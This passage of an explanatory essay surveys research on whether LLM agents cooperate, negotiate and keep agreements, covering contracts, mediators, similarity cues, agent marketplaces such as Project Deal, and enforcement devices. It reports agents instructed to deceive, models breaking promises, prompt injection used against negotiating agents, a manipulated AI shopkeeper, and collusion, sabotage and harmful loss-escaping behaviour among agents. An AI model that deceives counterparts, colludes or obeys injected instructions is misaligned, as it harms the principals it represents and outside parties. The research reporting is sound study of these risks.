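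The simulation only changes the shares of six fixed models, so it cannot show what would happen if someone designed a new agent to exploit the survivors. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents for future work. They also could not apply the test to reputation, where an agent's results depend on a changing set of partners.

### Telling agents how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested another mechanism: telling each agent how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They tested nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 mini. Without this information, all except GPT-4o again defected almost every time in a single prisoner's dilemma.

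Suppose an agent thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability *b* and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then yields 2*b* on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating looks better when *b* is above 1/2. This reasoning is controversial because the agent's choice does not cause the other player's. An agent that counts only the effects of its own action would still defect.

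Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and switched to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation when the score was based on how often the two gave the same answers to questions about moral choices or personality. Repetition, mediators and contracts all did better than this in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. Kundu and colleagues place the 72% result just above CoopEval's mediators, but they compare it with CoopEval's average over four games.

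A misleading score can also produce cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high scores even when the prompt said the scores came from random coin tosses. A rival could easily exploit an agent that trusts such scores by inventing a high one and then defecting.

### Contracts and mediators that agents learn to use

Researchers studied these mechanisms in artificial agents before language models could negotiate. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, propose contracts that moved rewards between them. They proved that if the range of possible contracts is rich enough and every agent observes the state of the game, every equilibrium without empty threats maximises the total reward. This is stronger than the result for CoopEval, where bad equilibria remain. However,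 Tewolde and colleagues note that contract systems that rule out wasteful outcomes can divide the gains very unequally.

In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained the mediator alongside the players instead of giving it a fixed rule. The mediator learns to maximise the total reward of the players who have joined it. Every *k* steps, each player chooses again whether to commit to the mediator or play alone, so the mediator has to keep making it worthwhile to join.

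### Contracts in the agents' own words

In earlier work, learning agents usually bargained over a number in a ready-made contract. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the terms themselves in a game called CT-Bench.

Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board. To move onto a red or blue square, a player must give up a chip of that color, but Red starts with no blue chips and Blue with no red ones. Players who reach the far corner get 20 points plus 5 for each chip they have left, and nothing otherwise. In the main version, players can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep these promises.

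On 20 of the 80 boards, each player could finish alone. On another 20, each needed exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red could finish alone but Blue needed Red's help.

Before the first move, the players could negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- A **code contract** lists the squares each player will pay for. The game makes the payments automatically, and a player who cannot pay scores zero.
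- A **natural-language contract** is the negotiation itself. Another model, Qwen-3-235B, rereads it before each move and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- A **points contract** transfers up to 20 points from a player who reaches the goal to the other player.

GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and two sizes of Qwen 3 each played against a copy of itself. The table gives averages across all six models. A broken promise here is a payment that a player promised outside the contract but did not make.

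| | Both players finish | Share of highest possible joint score | Broken promises | Both beat playing alone, on unequal boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 60% | 77% | 32% | 0% |
| Code | 79% | 89% | 29% | 6% |
| Natural language | 57% | 75% | 33% | 9% |
| Points | 62% | 78% | 30% | 10% |

Code contracts helped mainly by making promises less necessary. With contracts, players made 38% fewer non-binding promises but broke almost as large a share of them. Models that struggled without a contract gained most. The share of games in which both players finished rose from 26% to 68% for Qwen-3-30B and stayed at about 95% for Llama 4 Maverick. Without contracts, Qwen-3-30B broke 94% of its promises and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1%. Some of these broken promises may not have been deliberate, because a player who had run out of the right chips also counted as breaking a promise.

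Wyse and colleagues also tested a version in which players swapped chips on the spot, so no one had to rely on a later payment. In this version, code contracts raised the rate at which both players finished from 65% to only 71%. Contracts help more when one player has to act first and wait for the other.

Natural-language contracts did the most harm on boards where each player needed the other. There, both players finished in 46% of games with natural-language contracts, 61% with no contract and 79% with code contracts. The judge made only three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, so misreading does not explain the difference. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four squares the players needed per game. Players with code contracts usually arranged the rest by trading. Those with natural-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many trades, and when they refused one, they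 cited the existing contract 94% of the time.

### Unequal bargaining positions

On the boards where only Blue needed help, code contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. Red could have asked for more. For example, if Red can finish alone in six moves and score 70, a deal in which Red pays for one of Blue's moves and Blue pays for two of Red's could give Red 75 points and Blue 65 instead of nothing. To find such a deal, Red must plan a new route over blue squares while negotiating who will pay for them. The models often agreed that each player would pay for the same number of squares, which helped Blue but left Red no better off.

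Points are easier to bargain over, and the stronger side used its position more. In 39% of points contracts on these boards (74% for the Qwen models), only one player would receive anything. When Red presented an offer as final, it finished 7.4 points ahead on average.

The terms also depended on what the players knew about each other. GPT-4.1, playing Red, gained a net 12.9 points when both players could see each other's chips, goals and best routes, and 5.1 points when they could not. A player in a weak position may therefore have good reason to hide how much it needs a deal.

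Some players gained power only during the game. If both squares next to the goal were the same colour, one player could finish first and then refuse to help the other with its last steps. Players in this position broke 30% of their promises without a contract and 21% with a points contract, which could reward them for that help.

### Programs that models write and read

Program equilibrium, in which each player's program reads the other's, requires agents that understand code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested this ability on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% after they scrambled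 every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

The researchers then had agents running on Kimi K2 write programs that played each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds, after which both agents could study the results and rewrite their programs. They did this ten times. Some agents simply maximised their payoff, some were also told to avoid deception and exploitation, and others were told to deceive where it helped.

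All three types earned the most against the cooperative agents, which lost a few points to the other two types. In a selection test like CoopEval's, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used a more complicated game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player. In that game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix.

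These results provide little evidence about program equilibrium. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first meeting and much less afterwards, when they relied on the opponent's past actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies that reciprocate cooperation, which also work between players who cannot read each other's code.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced code with plain-language documents. In each round, one player either splits a sum equally or takes it all. Claude Opus 4.6 determines the choice by reading both players' documents and applying that player's rule to the other player. Of nine strategies, the best was "share if and only if the other would share with me". When both players used this rule, both sharing and both taking were consistent with it, and Claude chose sharing. Always sharing and always taking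 were the two worst strategies. In this game, the giver lost only about a fifth of what the recipient gained. Claude also only interpreted the rules and had no stake in the outcome, so the tournament shows that a model can administer conditional commitments, but not that it would choose to make them.

### Limits of the evidence

CoopEval's games have two or three players and at most four actions, and the prompt lists every payoff. Agents arranging a real transaction would also face the problem of private values that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* is a little closer to a real negotiation, but most of its results come from one game per board for each model. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) compares ways to make commitments in simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding, and finds that how well they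 work depends on the financial setting.

Enforcement in these experiments is also close to perfect. CoopEval's mediator always follows its published rule, and the software collects every payment due under a contract. Real contracts are often incomplete, and *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a proof that when they are, no mechanism can bring self-interested agents all the way to the best outcome for the group. Agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can reach that outcome.

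Developers have since replaced most of the models in CoopEval with stronger ones. Kundu and colleagues confirmed that newer models still defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, but they did not repeat the tests of mediators, contracts and reputation. Many of the failures to delegate came from CoopEval's weakest models, so mediators may now come closer to matching contracts. It is harder to predict how stronger models would use reputation, because even the better models in CoopEval used it poorly.

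## Can AI agents acting for different people reach and keep agreements without a central controller?

The agents in CoopEval played for points, and software enforced every contract they signed. Agents that act for real people have a harder job because they know only part of what their principals want, the other side keeps its limits secret, and someone has to deliver the goods after the deal is made.

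### Markets where agents trade for people

In Project Deal, the office market where Rowan bought Celine's bicycle, each of the 69 volunteers had $100 to spend. Anthropic reports that the volunteers' agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands, to test whether the choice of model mattered. In two of the four runs, counting the original, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Opus agents completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45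 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Celine's bicycle sold for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. In the two mixed runs, 28 participants had Opus once and Haiku once. Of these, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. They had seen the results of all four runs, so they may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. Outside an experiment, people see only one result and are even less likely to spot a bad price.

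Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how well agents predicted the preferences of the people they acted for. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each participant also ranked ten books, and their agent's ranking put 61% of the pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

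Suppose two agents swap books because each thinks its principal would prefer the other book, and each is right 61% of the time. If their errors are independent, both people gain in 37% of swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. Real agents probably do better, because they can hold out for books that seem much better, and they are less likely to be wrong about those. But skilful bargaining cannot correct a mistaken idea of what the principal wants. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their principals, not because they traded badly.

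Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, separate two causes of this problem. An agent may misunderstand what its principal said, or the principal may be unable to put everything into words. Better models reduce misunderstandings but may not help with wishes that people cannot express. The problem varies between markets. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about light, parks, the number of bedrooms and the age of the building. Shahidi and colleagues expect the complexity of people's wishes to be a good predictor of where agents are widely adopted.

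### What makes an agent a good bargainer

When only the price is at stake, an agent's main difficulty is not knowing the other side's limit, which is the most a buyer can pay or the least a seller can accept. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a Yale-led study, reports 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, and each agent's limit was secret. The software kept binding offers separate from messages, so the messages were cheap talk.

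The most successful model opened far above its cost and then lowered its price gradually. It won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. Gradual price cuts let a seller charge more to buyers who value the item highly, since they may accept early, without losing the buyers who wait. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. Some models made the more basic mistake of accepting prices beyond their own limits.

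In an MIT tournament described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), people wrote instructions for agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, warm agents tended to do better, while aggressive ones sometimes won good terms but more often ended up with no deal. This finding about tone is compatible with the Yale result about prices, because an agent can open with an ambitious offer, concede slowly and stay friendly throughout.

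Some models bargain much better than others. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models buy from simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. Results varied four times as much between models as between types of supplier. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max with one another and found instead that a model's advantage depends on its opponent. The suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* followed behaviour templates, which may explain why they affected results less than a rival model would.

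A generally stronger model can still lose to one trained specifically to negotiate. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to bargain as a buyer. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, it captured more than twice the share of the gains that GPT-5.4 captured as a buyer. A company that negotiates every day could pay for such training, while its customers would probably rely on a general assistant.

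These experiments mostly test whether agents can reach a deal. They provide little evidence of whether anyone would keep it, because Anthropic had promised that the goods in Project Deal would change hands, and an accepted offer in the Yale simulations was final.

### Instructions that the other side can see

Delegating a decision to an agent can change how the other side behaves, even if the agent is no cleverer than its principal. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in 1991 that, by hiring agents under contracts everyone can see, principals can reach cooperative outcomes that would not be equilibria if the principals played for themselves.

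Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma hires an agent and publicly promises it a bonus of 2 cents if both agents cooperate, 1 cent if both defect, and nothing if their actions differ. The agents, who care only about their bonuses, then face this game:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that expects the other to cooperate now wants to cooperate too, so a promise to cooperate is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because an agent that plans to defect loses its bonus if the other believes the promise. Talk is therefore useful between the agents, although the same promise would have been worthless between the principals themselves.

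Neither principal gains by openly choosing a different contract. If the row player rewards its agent for maximising the row player's own payoff, that agent will defect. The column player's agent can foresee this and will defect too, which leaves the row player with a payoff of 1 instead of 2. But if the contracts are secret, the row player can get 3 by rewarding its agent for defecting while the column player's agent still cooperates. The column player can foresee this, so it has no reason to rely on the arrangement.

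Visible instructions can also prevent a deal, because two principals may bind their agents to incompatible demands. For example, a seller may value an object at $40 and a buyer may value it at $60. If the seller publicly forbids its agent to accept less than $58, and the buyer forbids its agent to pay more than $42, the agents cannot trade.

An AI agent is given instructions instead of a bonus. In Project Deal, these instructions were private, and Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether its items sold or on the prices it paid. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining did get about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. This loosely fits the theory that a hidden instruction cannot deter anyone, although a hidden instruction could still make an agent hold out longer.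 Anthropic doubts that the agents were just bad at following instructions. One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout.

### What could hold them to a deal

Even if the other side can see an agent's instructions, the agent's principal may change them, switch the agent off or refuse to pay. The table compares ways to prevent this.

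| Device | What it verifies | Whom the parties must trust | How it can fail | Is it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow and deposits | That the money exists and, if someone checks, that the goods arrived | Whoever holds the money and settles disputes | Wrong or biased rulings, or theft by the holder | Yes, widely, in online marketplaces and house sales |
| Self-executing contracts | That a condition visible to the software holds | The programmers, the network that runs the code and any source of outside facts | Programming errors and false data | Yes, mainly for trading digital assets |
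| Hardware attestation | Which program is running | The chip maker | Stolen keys, or a program whose behaviour no one can predict | Yes, to protect data, but rarely for bargaining |
| Persistent identity and reputation | How someone using this identity behaved before | Whoever issues identities and keeps the records | New names, fake reviews and changes of model | Yes, for human sellers, but only beginning for AI agents |
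| The principal's legal liability | Nothing in advance, though a court can examine the evidence later | The courts | Principals who are anonymous, abroad or bankrupt, and claims too small to pursue | Yes, including for some automated contracts |

**Escrow and deposits.** With escrow, Rowan could pay $65 to a third party, who would pass it to Celine once she handed over the bicycle. Alipay began as an escrow service for shoppers on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. Deposits can secure other promises too, but they have to be large if breaches are hard to prove. If a trader can gain $40 by cheating and the deposit holder detects half of all cheating, the deposit must be more than $80 to deter cheating. If the holder also confiscates one honest deposit in 20 by mistake, honest traders lose more than $4 per deal on average, a third of the median price in Project Deal.

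**Self-executing contracts** are programs that hold the parties' deposits and pay out under fixed rules. They work well when the promise is itself a digital payment, as it was for the code contracts in CT-Bench. But a program cannot check whether a bicycle's brakes work, so someone must report this, and the parties must then trust that person.

The program also executes any mistakes in its code. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as code on the Ethereum ledger, and took cryptocurrency worth about $50 million. Most of the network's participants then agreed to change the ledger and return the money, which showed that people could override supposedly automatic enforcement.

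**Hardware attestation.** Players who commit by reading each other's programs need to know that the code they read is the code that runs. Some processors can provide evidence of this by computing a digital fingerprint of the program they have loaded and signing it with a secret key. The other side then compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has inspected. Apple uses a related system so that iPhones send certain AI requests only to servers whose software outsiders can examine. In 2018, researchers used a flaw called Foreshadow to extract such keys from Intel processors, which would have let them forge the evidence.

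Even perfect attestation would not show whether a language model will keep an agreement. The model's behaviour depends on its instructions, so the fingerprint would have to cover those too, and no one can yet tell from a neural network's parameters whether the network will cooperate. The other side could instead test a copy of the agent many times, but it would then learn the highest price the agent was willing to pay. The agent must also control the money it promises, because attestation does not stop its principal from emptying the account.

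**Identity and reputation.** *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that verifiable credentials, which are digital records that others can check, could help agents establish trust. They matter because reputation fails if cheats can easily start again under a new name. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point by defecting against a cooperator. If everyone trusts newcomers and the fee for a new name is less than 1 point, a player can profit by changing names and cheating in every round. Charging more for names or distrusting newcomers would prevent this, but either would also hurt honest newcomers.

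Reputation is also harder to rely on with AI agents because a company can replace the model behind a name overnight, so a good record may describe an agent that no longer exists. Attaching the reputation to the principal may therefore make more sense. The models in CoopEval also made poor use of reputation, even when the records were accurate.

**Legal liability.** Some law already covers agents that transact on people's behalf, so Anthropic's claim in its account of Project Deal that policy and legal frameworks for them "simply don't exist yet" is too strong. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount, and rejected the airline's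 argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to make binding deals with suppliers.

It is less clear what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. If the agent were human, the seller could often enforce the deal, provided the buyer had made it look as though the agent had authority to agree. A limit the seller didn't know about would not protect the buyer. Telling sellers the limit might, but they would then have little reason to ask for less than $500.

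Mistakes raise another problem. In 2020, Singapore's highest court considered trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of an error, the court asked what the programmer knew when writing the software. This test is hard to apply to a language model, because no one writes its individual replies.

### The case for optimism

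Ronald Coase argued that parties can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if bargaining costs little enough. Shahidi and colleagues ask in their title whether AI agents could bring about a "Coasean singularity", in which those costs fall dramatically. Learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking compliance all take people's time. Suppose two people would gain $30 between them from the sale of a used desk, but haggling would take each of them an hour, which they value at $20. Haggling would cost them $40 in total, so they will not bother. If agents can do the same work for a few cents, the sale becomes worthwhile.

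Agents that are cheap to use could also make more elaborate arrangements practical. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of two people's assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something that matters more to the person it represents. Few people would negotiate with a stranger over a hotel room, but their assistants could do so in seconds. Shahidi and colleagues add that agents could lower the cost of finding out what people want, enforcing commitments and checking identities. This would make it feasible to use market designs that have so far existed mainly in theory.

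Agents may also help people who rarely bargain. Most people buy a house perhaps once a decade, but the professionals they face negotiate sales every day. In *PieArena* (2026), several AI negotiators matched or outperformed top business students on cases from business-school courses. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), groups of language models achieved about the same total gains as groups of people, although the models traded more cautiously.

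But lower transaction costs would not remove every obstacle to agreement. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes there are no such costs, and in their example with evenly spread values, the best procedure still loses about 16% of the possible gains. Making messages easier to send can also make a market work worse. Shahidi and colleagues note that job applications have become so easy to send that many firms receive several times as many as before. Each applicant has a reason to send more, but when everyone does, employers struggle more to find the right person. Better agents could worsen this prisoner's dilemma.

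### Who could lose

Stanford HAI reports a study in which sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally matched agents. A price difference only moves money from one side to the other, and a few dollars on a bicycle may not matter much. But small losses would add up if agents negotiate far more often than people do, as Tomašev and colleagues expect. A buyer who overpaid by $2.50 on each of 1,000 purchases would lose $2,500, and Project Deal suggests that the buyer might never notice.

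**Other parties can manipulate a principal's agent.** Journalists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). MIT Sloan reports that prompt injection, which hides instructions to the other side's agent in an ordinary message, could be highly effective in the MIT tournament. The theory of cheap talk doesn't account for such messages, because it assumes that words can change what a listener believes but not what the listener is trying to achieve. An agent that mistakes its opponent's words for its principal's orders could agree to a deal that no self-interested party would accept.

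Two agents may keep an agreement that harms people outside it, as colluding sellers do, and the mechanisms that make agreements reliable would make these more reliable too. In *Claude Coke* (2026), Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues ran a simulated economy in which agent-run businesses often went bankrupt. They found that the ways a loss-making agent could escape its losses were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web.

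Harm can also spread without bad intent. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices, and warn that a similar failure among AI agents could spread to the wider economy. They suggest partly insulating agent markets, for instance by giving agents their own currency. But no firm can do this alone, so the safeguard itself depends on solving a cooperation problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, and notes that existing institutions rely on people being able to supervise at human speed.

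Most ways of binding agents to an agreement give some intermediary new powers over everyone who depends on it. A company that holds every agent's deposits could freeze them, and one that issues identities could shut a trader out of the market. The developer of a popular model might have even more influence. If buyers and sellers both use its agents, how it trains them affects how hard each side bargains and how the gains are divided.

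Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. A lawyer decides how far to go for one client, who can hire someone else, whereas an AI developer's decision could shape both sides of millions of deals, including deals between people who don't know that their agents run on the same model.
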